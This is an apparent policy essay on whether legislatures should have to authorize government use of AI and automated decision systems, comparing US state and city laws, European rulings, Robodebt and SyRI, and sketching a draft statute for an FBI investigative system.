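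The new law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), lets police use facial recognition for 14 purposes, with conditions:

- The software must find at least 98 percent of true matches in a relevant federal test, with minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
- Police can't cite a match to show probable cause for a warrant, but a match can serve as evidence of innocence.
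- Police can't follow an identified person through public places in real time, or build a face database from live video.
- Each department must publish its policy and a yearly report on its searches.
- An operator who runs a search for any other purpose commits a misdemeanor, and the department must fire anyone who does it twice.

Friedman's argument about defaults predicts roughly this result. Police wanted the tool back and had to accept conditions to get it, which the trade group called the most stringent in the country. The 2022 law also set rules for the State Police, which the ban had not covered. Virginia is therefore decent evidence against the claim that legislators never get around to lifting a ban. But it is only one case, police already knew they wanted the technology, and one law could cover every department.

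Virginia also shows how little a legislature can bind its successors. The 2021 act required any later authorization to keep the technology under the department's "exclusive control" and to make officers get a warrant for its data. EPIC had expected the first condition to rule out commercial services such as Clearview AI. The 2022 legislature dropped both conditions. The 14 purposes are also broad. Police may use the software to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, however minor, as well as possible witnesses and people they have lawfully detained.

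### New York's LOADinG Act

New York legislators tried to require explicit authorization for nearly every important automated decision in state government. The first version of the New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) would have barred agencies from using algorithms to deliver public services, or in any function that affected someone's legal rights, unless a law specifically authorized the use. The ban would have applied even to software that only helped a person decide. A revised Senate draft in January 2024 exempted basic tools such as spreadsheets and replaced "public services" with state benefits, but kept the authorization rule.

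The authorization rule was dropped from New York's LOADinG Act on June 3, 2024. Both houses passed the bill three days later, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, according to Plural Policy's *Enacts the legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)*.

| Version | When an agency could use an automated system that affects benefits or rights |
|---|---|
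| Drafts of June 2023 and January 2024 | If the use was "specifically authorized in law" |
| Act signed in December 2024 | If the system was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review" |
| Amendment signed in February 2025 | No such condition |

The act Hochul signed was still fairly demanding. The New York State Senate defined meaningful human review as oversight by trained people who understood the system's limits and could change its decisions. Agencies would also have had to assess each system every two years, send the assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before deployment, and stop using any system that proved discriminatory.

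But when Hochul signed the law, she wrote that changes "were necessary" (Justin, 2024, *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*). Eight weeks later she signed an amendment that removed the human-review rule and the assessments. Neither was due to take effect until December 2025, so no agency ever had to follow them.

The New York State Legislature's amendment requires agencies to list the automated tools they use for hiring and other employment decisions, and requires the state to keep a public inventory of AI systems that affect people's safety, welfare or rights. According to Byte Back, a law-firm newsletter, the amendment kept the protections that stop agencies from dismissing or replacing state employees because of AI. Lawmakers had told Justin that they worried about software deciding who gets social benefits. Public employees had unions to defend their part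 of the bill, while benefit applicants probably had nobody with comparable influence.

The same thing happened to another act in 2025, on automated decisions by government agencies. In January 2026 its sponsor introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would repeal much of it and instead require local governments and public universities to list their employment tools "to the extent feasible".

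New York's switch from authorization to human review also left it with a much weaker safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring human review can make a faulty system look acceptable. The paper recommends that an agency justify its system in writing before the public or an elected body decides whether to allow it. It suggests that cities could copy a procedure some already use for surveillance technology.

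### City councils and surveillance technology

In 2016 the ACLU began a campaign for local laws that require a city council to approve surveillance technology before police or other departments use it. Under a typical ordinance, the department must publish a report on what the technology does and a policy on how staff may use it. The council then holds a public meeting and votes. According to EFF, the digital rights group, Oakland's council may approve a technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the proposal protects privacy and civil rights, and no less costly or less intrusive alternative would work.

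Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing*, found active oversight in 50 to 60 percent of the 14 places, on average about two and a half years after they adopted their rules. Seven were active and four were inactive. Two had adopted their laws too recently to judge, and Fidler couldn't verify what had happened in Nashville. The inactive places were mostly small, so their police may have had little to submit. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had gone furthest, approving purchases or policies, demanding changes to policies and completing their yearly reports.

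These figures measure whether councils took any action, so they don't show how often councils refused. Outright refusals seem uncommon, although Nashville's council shelved a proposal for license plate readers in April 2021 after a long public fight. Critics on the left call the procedure a rubber stamp that makes surveillance look legitimate. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, as Justice Kagan noted about the FCC's fund. A police chief who expects a hostile hearing may rewrite a policy or never submit the request, and nobody records that as a refusal.

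Some departments ignored the rules. Seattle passed its first ordinance in 2013, but months after it took effect the police had not submitted any technologies. In 2016 journalists revealed that the department had secretly bought Geofeedia, a program for monitoring and locating social media users. The department conceded that it might have broken the ordinance, and in 2017 the council passed a stronger one. Eight of the 14 places Fidler studied gave residents some limited right to sue to enforce the rules. Only three banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors, which can keep a tool secret from courts and the public.

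San Diego's authorization requirement covered too much. The city had installed smart streetlights in 2016 to save energy and study traffic, and the police used their cameras in investigations without telling the public. In August 2022 the council responded with an ordinance that gave departments one year to get approval for every surveillance technology they already had. KPBS (2024), the local public broadcaster, reported that the city's list ran to more than 300 items, including Google Maps and email newsletter software. Police had reported on more than 70 technologies and sent about two dozen to the city's privacy board, but only a handful of items, including a new set of smart streetlights, had won the council's approval.

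As the deadline approached, the council extended it by three years. In January 2024 it voted 6 to 2 to exempt police databases, fixed security cameras on city property and many ordinary business applications. Exempting Google Maps made sense, but losing oversight of the police databases was more serious, because one of them shares arrest records, photographs and field interviews with dozens of agencies. KPBS had also found that Customs and Border Protection could access it.

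A late amendment exempted software that the police use to analyze data from sources the council had already approved or exempted. The council could therefore approve a camera for traffic studies and never vote on an AI model that later searches the footage for a particular person. Council President Sean Elo-Rivera objected that such software "supercharges" technology the council has approved.

Harvard's Belfer Center describes the drafting problem behind San Diego's trouble, which is that a definition of surveillance technology has to be broad enough to cover future inventions but narrow enough for a city to apply. If San Diego's council couldn't get through 300 items, Congress could not realistically vote separately on every high-impact federal system. San Diego's experience therefore supports O'Keefe's short list, or Virginia's method of writing one law about one technology.

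Mayors have resisted these ordinances much as a president might resist a similar federal law. A later Lawfare article says that in 2019 the St. Louis mayor's office surprised the sponsors of a surveillance bill by proposing its own executive order. The office said accountability for surveillance had to "rest firmly on the Mayor".

### Decisions without an official in Germany and the EU

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let agencies decide individual cases entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the agency no discretion or room for judgment. The provision can be a regulation rather than an act of parliament. Parliament passed section 35a as part of a tax modernization law, which lets tax offices assess returns by computer when nothing calls for an official's attention. The software must send some returns to officials at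 random, and officials must be able to select others themselves.

This division of work is sensible because a computer can check whether someone qualifies for a fixed allowance, but not whether hardship justifies an exception. Section 35a's weakness is that it covers only full automation. If it applied to the hypothetical disability claims that an official signs in batches of 200, the agency could argue that the rule didn't apply because an official had signed them. A court would then have to decide whether spending three seconds on each claimant amounts to a human decision.

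Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorized by a law that protects the people affected, so a government agency will usually need such a law. A separate directive sets a comparable rule for police.

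In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency, SCHUFA, whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that test, an American agency couldn't avoid the rule by having an official approve a score without much thought. The test is also stricter than the Office of Personnel Management's view of hiring tools, because it depends on how much people rely on a score in practice.

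### A German police law that was too vague

German courts also examine whether an authorizing law is good enough. In 2017, police in the state of Hesse began using hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's software that links separate police databases and looks for connections among people, places and events. Hesse's parliament passed a provision specifically authorizing this kind of analysis in 2018, whereas the US Congress has never passed a law on ICE's Palantir tools. Hamburg passed a nearly identical provision but had not yet used it.

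In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that both provisions violated the constitutional right to control one's personal data. Police had lawfully collected the data, but the court held that combining it could reveal things about a person that no single file contained, so the analysis needed its own justification. The more data the police could include and the more freely the software could search it, the stronger the reason they needed. The provisions set almost no limit on the data or the method, yet they let police run an analysis well before anyone posed a specific danger.

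The court didn't forbid such software, but it told legislatures to either narrow the data and methods by law or allow broad analysis only against serious, identifiable threats. Legislatures could leave technical details to the police as long as they set the main limits themselves. The judges were particularly wary of self-learning systems, whose reasoning might depart from what humans had programmed and become hard to check.

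The ruling voided Hamburg's provision immediately. Hesse could keep using its system under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023, and its parliament rewrote the law that July. In Germany, the authorization requirement led to real limits only after a court rejected the legislature's first attempt. The ruling also required separate approval for analysis of existing data, which San Diego's council exempted a year later.

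### Live facial recognition under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to O'Keefe's scheme than any of these laws. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that permits it and sets detailed rules.

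Even where a country passes a law giving police this power, a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

The ban doesn't cover national security or the military, though, and police who run recorded footage through the same software face looser rules. The requirement for a national law also didn't protect people in Hungary, where the governing party had enough votes to pass whatever it wanted. In March 2025, parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended one. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June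 anyway.

### British police after the *Bridges* ruling

British police began using live facial recognition without a statute specifically authorizing it. They relied on their common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, which resemble the general authority that US agencies cite. South Wales Police began testing the technology in 2017 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces at about 50 events in two years. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued after encountering the cameras twice, once while shopping and once at a protest.

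In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges. The European Convention on Human Rights lets police interfere with people's privacy only "in accordance with the law", and the court found that the existing rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was also inadequate, and it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges thought the force's use of the software on these two occasions had been proportionate, and they didn't require an act of Parliament, since clearer police policies could fix the problem.

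Police forces therefore wrote clearer policies. The College of Policing published national guidance in 2022, South Wales resumed its deployments, and by 2024 British forces were scanning millions of faces a year. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025, more than five years after the ruling. Britain is probably the most useful comparison with Virginia, because both ended up with rules on watch lists or searches but British police largely wrote their own, whereas Virginia's police had to stop until legislators wrote them.

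Parliament relaxed the British version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations can make most automated decisions without a specific authorizing law, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the most expensive example of an automated system without a legal basis. Australian law required the benefits agency to calculate a person's entitlement from what they earned in each two-week period. From 2016 the agency used software that took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year and treated any mismatch with their benefit record as a possible debt. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed benefits during the term could appear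 to have underreported their income. The agency demanded the money unless recipients could prove they didn't owe it, often with payslips from years earlier. Michigan's MiDAS made a similar mistake when it spread workers' pay across several months.

The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. It promised refunds in 2020, settled a class action for A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. The refunds and settlements total more than A$1.3 billion. Families have linked several suicides to the scheme.

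Australian officials already had authority to use computers when they ran Robodebt, so a rule requiring that authority would not have stopped the scheme. Since the 1990s, Australia's social security legislation has let the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. The problem was that the government's formula contradicted the statute's income test. An American law that simply allowed an agency to "use AI" in a benefits program would likewise not stop the agency from using a formula that contradicts the program's statute.

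A rule requiring Parliament to approve the scheme itself might well have stopped it. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and officials knew that the plan needed a change in the law. But according to the royal commission that later investigated, the proposal that ministers took to cabinet in 2015 indicated that no new legislation was necessary. If ministers had needed a vote, somebody would have had to explain the income test to Parliament. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against several debts in 2017, but those rulings weren't public, and the department neither appealed them nor changed its practice.

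The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, plain-language explanations for the public, and a body with power to audit the systems. The government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle, and began consulting on the legal framework in November 2024. That year it also replaced the appeals tribunal with a new tribunal and a council that looks for systemic problems in government decisions. These reforms apply broadly to how agencies automate, and wouldn't require Parliament to approve each system.

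### SyRI, which had a statute

The Dutch government asked its parliament for authorization before using SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labor fraud. The law authorizing SyRI took effect in 2014 and listed 17 broad categories of data, including employment, debts, housing, education and health insurance. Parliament passed it without serious opposition, although the country's data protection authority had criticized it. Local governments then requested SyRI projects mainly in poor neighborhoods.

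Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate goal and that the government could use new technology for it. But the state wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people in the database could check how the system worked. The state also didn't have to tell people that it had processed their data or flagged them. The judges thought SyRI's focus on poor neighborhoods could lead to discrimination, which nobody could rule out without more information. The government ended SyRI without appealing.

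Dutch legislators voted for the SyRI statute, which named the kind of system, its purpose and its data. On paper, that was everything a supporter of explicit authorization would ask for. But the legislators did not insist on seeing the model or on having people told about it. In 2024 the Dutch Senate passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies and private companies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

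Judges in The Hague and Germany could reject these laws because European and German law protects personal data and private life even against a legislature. The US Constitution protects them much less, and an American court can't strike down a federal statute merely because it is vague about data. Due process might help someone who lost a benefit because of a secret score, as it did in Idaho, but it would do little for someone whom the system had only flagged. If Congress passed a law like the Dutch one, the law would probably survive in court, and the government could then cite it in answer to any challenge to its authority.

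## What an authorizing statute should specify

American courts probably wouldn't strike down a vague authorizing law, so any real limits on a government AI system would have to be in the law's text. Congress wrote similar limits for Total Information Awareness, a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was developing in the early 2000s to search large collections of records for signs of terrorist plots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, the Senate voted to restrict the program on January 23, 2003, in an amendment to a spending bill. The restriction became law four weeks later as part of the *Consolidated Appropriations Resolution, 2003* (2003).

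Under the law reproduced in Electronic Privacy Information Center's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, no federal agency could deploy any part of the program until the defense secretary had given Congress a detailed description of it, including the data it would use. Congress then had to pass both a "specific authorization by law" and a specific appropriation. The rule exempted military operations abroad and some foreign intelligence work. In effect, Congress applied O'Keefe's default prohibition to a single program. Congress never had to vote on deployment, because in September 2003 House and Senate negotiators ended the program's funding and told DARPA to close the office that ran it (Congressional Record, *Joint Explanatory Statement*, 2003).

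Secure Flight, the TSA program that checks airline passengers against terrorist watchlists, eventually met the conditions Congress set for it. Congress barred TSA from deploying it, except for testing, until it met ten requirements, including ones on false matches, redress for passengers, safeguards against abuse and the reliability of the cost estimates. The Associated Press reported that GAO at first found nine of the ten unmet. DHS certified in September 2008 that it had met them all, but GAO's own review found that TSA generally hadn't met five (GAO 2010). TSA did more work, and by January 2009 GAO thought the program was ready to start. TSA met the last condition in 2010.

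The conditions delayed the program by several years, but they also led GAO to catch DHS's mistaken certification. They did less to control the program after launch. In 2014, GAO still had to recommend that TSA systematically record how many matching errors Secure Flight made and why.

### What *INS v. Chadha* rules out

The Constitution doesn't allow a statute to let a congressional committee approve each AI system or switch one off, though this would be much quicker than passing laws. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a provision that let either house of Congress cancel the Immigration and Naturalization Service's decision to suspend a deportation. The House had used it against Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional because when Congress changes the legal rights of people outside the legislative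 branch, both houses must pass the measure and send it to the president.

Later cases ruled out the obvious ways around this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The Court rejected vetoes by both houses acting without the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, can't carry out the law. Congress also put nine of its members on a board that could block decisions about Washington's airports, and claimed that they served only as individuals. The Court rejected that too.

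O'Keefe's Congressional AI Research Office could therefore test a system and advise members, but Congress couldn't give it the power to approve one. A law that let GAO decide when an agency may start using a system would also be risky. It would be safer for the agency to certify that it has met the conditions and for GAO to publish its own assessment.

When a losing bidder protests a federal contract, the agency usually has to wait while GAO reviews the protest. Two appeals courts upheld this requirement, partly because the wait is limited and the agency can override it. Congress might be able to create a similar short pause for AI systems when an employee reports serious misuse, but the Supreme Court has never decided the limits on such pauses.

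Congress still writes legislative vetoes, and by one count it enacted nearly 1,000 more between 1983 and 2013, mostly requiring a committee's approval. Agencies often comply because they need the committees' goodwill at budget time. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) describes how NASA promised in 1984 not to exceed certain spending ceilings without the appropriations committees' consent. NASA preferred that to asking for a new law whenever costs changed. An agency could make a similar promise about AI, but a president who wanted to misuse the system could break that promise without violating any statute.

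A veto clause can also leave an agency with more authority than Congress intended. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Court struck out a veto and left the rest of the law standing. If Congress let the FBI use a system only with a committee's approval, a court might strike out the approval requirement and leave the FBI free to use the system without it. Congress can prevent this by stating in the law that the authority ends if a court invalidates any of its conditions.

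### Lawful forms of approval

| Form | What happens if Congress does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new statute for each system | The system stays off | Other business can crowd it out |
| Fast-track resolution of approval | The system stays off | Members usually can't amend the proposal |
| Fast-track resolution of disapproval | The system goes ahead | The president can veto it |
| Report-and-wait period | The system goes ahead after a fixed time | Congress must pass a law to stop it |
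| Limit on spending | The system stays off while the limit lasts | Congress may have to renew the limit every year |

A joint resolution satisfies *Chadha* just as a bill does, because both houses pass it and the president signs it. Fast-track rules set deadlines for committees and limit debate, so a resolution is much harder to block by delay. A president would rarely veto approval of his own proposal. Disapproval procedures are a weak check on a sitting president because he would probably veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to stop the system.

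Fast-track approval only partly suits O'Keefe's plan. He wants Congress to bargain over safeguards, but fast-track procedures usually limit amendments, so members would have to negotiate before the president submitted the proposal. Limits on Senate debate would also remove the minority's main leverage. Either house can later change its own fast-track rules without a new law.

Lawyers disagree about whether approval requirements are always constitutional. The REINS Act, a bill introduced many times in Congress, would stop major agency rules from taking effect until Congress approved them. Critics say this amounts to a one-house veto, since either house could block a rule by doing nothing. Supporters answer that Congress may withdraw a power and then consider requests to use it. An AI statute would be easier to defend if it first clearly prohibited the use, so that anything the president sent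 to Congress was only a proposal, than if it left the agency's existing authority in place and merely added an approval step.

Approval requirements can also discourage presidents from seeking authority. After *Chadha*, Congress required a joint resolution to approve any presidential plan to reorganize agencies. The Reagan administration apparently found this so burdensome that it didn't seek to renew its reorganization authority when that authority expired.

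Congress could combine these forms. It could require approval for the first deployment of a dangerous system and a report-and-wait period for later changes, and use a spending limit to quickly stop a system it has just learned about.

### Function, purpose, data and users

Congress would first have to decide whether to define the covered systems by technique or by effect. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's bill, H.R. 7532, used both approaches. It covered software that used machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence", but its duty to notify people depended on the output's role in decisions about them. A definition by technique might miss a scheme like Robodebt, which caused harm through simple averaging, while a definition based only on effect could cover a caseworker's spreadsheet.

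The statute would probably work better if it described the function it covers, such as "software that ranks or proposes people for criminal investigation", and exempted tools that only store or display records. Unlike O'Keefe's proposal, it wouldn't exempt narrow AI, because a model that only ranks suspects could be more dangerous than a general chatbot that drafts memos. The law should also cover successor programs, as the Total Information Awareness provision did, so that an agency can't escape it by renaming or moving a program.

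Congress can list either the purposes it allows or the purposes it forbids. A list of allowed purposes is safer because anything it leaves out stays illegal. But Virginia's list of 14 allowed purposes is so broad that it excludes little police work, so the list also needs to be short. A few prohibitions are still worth stating, such as a ban on selecting people for their political views, in case an agency interprets an allowed purpose too broadly.

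The statute should have a separate clause on data because the Constitution barely limits what the government does with records once it has them lawfully. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that officials may reuse data in a setting where they couldn't lawfully have collected it. Congress could name specific databases, rather than the broad categories in the Dutch SyRI law, and require a new vote to add one. Adding data would then take longer, but a new database can change what a system does more than a better model would.

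The statute should also say who may operate the system. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, still depended on skilled people to structure the analysis and interpret the results, which is a reason to require training. In criminal investigations, the greater danger is political misuse, so Congress could let political appointees choose which crimes to prioritize but forbid them to enter or remove names.

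### Testing, review and records

The effect of a testing rule depends on which measure of accuracy it uses. Suppose a system screens 260 million adults for a crime that 26,000 of them are committing, finds all 26,000, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 260,000 innocent people, so ten of every eleven people on its list would be innocent. A vendor could truthfully call this system 99.9 percent accurate. Congress should therefore limit the share of flagged people who are innocent, and someone other than the agency should check the figure. A minimum rate of correct matches, like Virginia's for facial recognition, wouldn't limit that share by itself.

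A requirement for human review needs enough detail that an official can't meet it by signing a list. Congress could require the reviewer to read the underlying records and write reasons that would justify the decision without the system's score. It could also limit the number of names the system produces to what the staff can review. If a careful review takes two hours, 50 people each working 2,000 hours a year can review 50,000 names a year.

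Notice and appeal are straightforward for benefits, because the agency can tell claimants about the model when it decides their cases. For investigations, Congress could delay the notice, as federal wiretap law already does. That law generally requires the government to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, unless a judge postpones the notice.

The logs should include the names that officials decided not to pursue. An administration could abuse the system by going after its opponents or by dropping every lead about its allies, and only a record of rejected leads would reveal the favoritism toward allies. Agencies can currently leave many AI logs out of the federal record, so the statute would have to classify these logs as federal records and set how long the agency must keep them. Auditors could then compare how the system and its reviewers treated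 similar people from different parties.

The statute should set the contents and deadlines of reports to Congress and a consequence for lateness, since DHS and the Small Business Administration both published their AI inventories months late.

### Expiry, remedies and penalties

An expiry date would force Congress to vote again, as one did with the NSA's phone records program, and to reconsider a technology that may have changed since the law passed. But Congress would have to find time to renew the authority, and members might extend it inside a spending bill without reading the reports.

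If breaking a safeguard can void an approval, as O'Keefe suggests, Congress would have to decide who determines that an agency has broken one. After *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, a congressional committee or GAO can't make that decision. A court could, or the statute could void the approval after an event that takes little judgment to identify, such as a missed reporting deadline.

Congress would also have to decide who can sue. The APA offers no damages, and people who were only flagged may lack standing. A statute could provide damages for people whom an agency investigated through an unauthorized search, and require judges to exclude the resulting evidence from criminal trials. It could also let one house of Congress sue, though that house would still have to show a concrete injury. Criminal penalties deter officials only if prosecutors bring cases, and prosecutors answer to the president, so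 private lawsuits and the exclusion of evidence matter more here than in most statutes.

### A draft for a system that proposes investigations

O'Keefe's example, a system that combines agencies' records to find crimes, is the hardest to write rules for. A cautious first statute might let the FBI use a limited version:

1. **Ban.** No federal agency may use software to search records about the public and propose people for criminal investigation, except as this act allows. The ban covers successor programs and any part that another agency takes over.
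2. **Purposes.** The FBI may operate one system to propose investigations of fraud against federal health programs and money laundering. It may not use the system for other crimes, or select anyone for their speech, religion, votes or donations.
3. **Data.** The system may use Medicare and Medicaid billing records, company ownership records, and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The FBI may not add another source without a new law.
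4. **Users.** Only trained career employees of the FBI may operate it. Political appointees and White House staff may not add or remove a name, or see anyone's score.
5. **Tests.** Before deployment, at least half of the people the system proposes in tests must prove, on full review, to warrant investigation. Outside testers must check the figure, and GAO must publish its own assessment. If the share falls below half for two quarters in a row, the FBI must stop using the system.
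6. **Review.** An agent must read the records behind each proposal and write reasons that stand without the score. The FBI must limit proposals to the number its agents can review this way.
7. **Notice.** Prosecutors must tell defendants before trial if the system proposed them. The FBI must notify everyone else it investigated within a year of closing the case, unless a judge postpones the notice. They may ask the FBI to correct its records.
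8. **Logs.** The FBI must keep a record of every search, instruction and rejected proposal for ten years. Its inspector general, GAO, and the senior members of both parties on the judiciary committees may inspect it.
9. **Changes.** The FBI may fix security flaws and improve the interface at any time. It may replace the AI model if the new one passes the same tests and the FBI sends the results to Congress 30 days beforehand.
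10. **Reports.** Every six months the FBI must report its proposals, investigations and errors. If a report is more than 30 days late, the FBI must suspend the system until it submits one.
11. **Expiry.** The authority ends after three years. It ends sooner if a court strikes down any of these limits.
12. **Remedies.** Courts must exclude evidence that comes from a use this act forbids, and people harmed by one may sue for damages. Willful violations are crimes.

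This draft authorizes a far narrower system than the one O'Keefe imagines, which would also draw on camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications. The narrower purposes make the test in clause 5 more realistic, because the crimes leave traces in the records the system would search and the FBI could check the system's proposals against closed cases.

Clause 5 would be the hardest to enforce. The FBI could raise its score by deciding that more of the proposals warranted investigation, so the outside testers would have to judge a random sample without seeing the FBI's answers. The president can dismiss an inspector general, so clause 8 also gives GAO and both parties access.

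### How fast models change

An average time to enactment is misleading because most bills never become law. Congress enacted only 2 percent of the 16,601 measures its members introduced in 2019 and 2020, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Roll Call's *It Can Take Years for a Lawmaker to Get a Bill Enacted* (2018) found that fewer than a third of House members had one of their own bills become law during their two-year first term. But the amendment on Total Information Awareness went from a Senate vote to law in 28 days because it was part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass.

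AI companies replace their models much faster than Congress usually passes laws. After releasing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, OpenAI released eight more numbered generations of its main model, through GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026. That is one every 58 days on average, based on dates from endoflife.date, a community-maintained site. OpenAI plans to shut GPT-5 down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. Anthropic has retired some models sooner. Its *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as retired in June 2026. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

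Suppose an agency had started building a system on GPT-5 the day it came out, spent six months on development and testing, and then waited a year for Congress to approve it. Approval would have come two months after OpenAI shut the model down, and six more generations would have appeared during the year in Congress. With a fast-track vote within 45 days, the agency could have used the model for about eight months before it had to seek approval again.

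Over the draft's three years, an agency that kept each model for its full 16 months would have to switch at least twice. If the approval named the model, each switch would need a new act. The draft instead approves a function, and clause 9 lets the FBI replace the model after testing and a 30-day wait. The wait is permissible under *Chadha* because Congress could stop the change only by passing a law. OpenAI generally gives six months' notice before retiring a model, so the FBI could finish this process while the old model was still running.

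An agency can also sometimes keep an old model. It could run an open model on its own computers, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for continued access. But the agency would give up better models, which might make fewer mistakes about innocent people.

The same clause creates a risk because a new model could pass the old tests and still behave differently in cases they didn't cover. O'Keefe wants Congress to judge a system's character as well as its scores. His examples of permitted changes are maintenance, better interfaces and stronger security, and he doesn't say whether an agency could replace the model. Congress could require the agency to add new test cases for each replacement, with a fast-track disapproval vote as a backup. It should require a new vote for new data, new crimes or weaker human review, because none of these depends on how often companies release models.

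### What each side would probably accept

| Element | General authority is enough | General rules | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until Congress approves | No | Not necessary | Yes, for high-risk functions |
| Listed purposes and data | Only where program statutes already set them | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, for each system |
| Testing before use | Yes, if agencies set the standard | Yes, with standards in law | Yes, with results sent to Congress |
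| Review, notice and appeal | Review where practical | Yes | Yes, mostly through general rules |
| Logs and reports | Yes, if the burden is small | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh approval for risky changes | No | For major changes, by the agency | Yes, by Congress |
| Expiry | No | Perhaps | Yes, for the riskiest systems |
| New lawsuits or penalties | No | Yes, for people harmed | Yes, including criminal penalties |

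Few people in the dispute have commented on every element, so these predictions are partly guesses. People who think general authority is enough would probably accept the testing, review and reporting clauses most readily, because OMB already asks agencies for much of this. They would object most to the ban and the expiry date, which make an agency's authority depend on future votes.

Supporters of general rules would want the notice, appeal and logging clauses to cover benefit systems as well, where far more people would use them. They might accept one statute that applied those clauses to every high-impact system but limited the ban to the systems on O'Keefe's short list. O'Keefe would probably support that combination.
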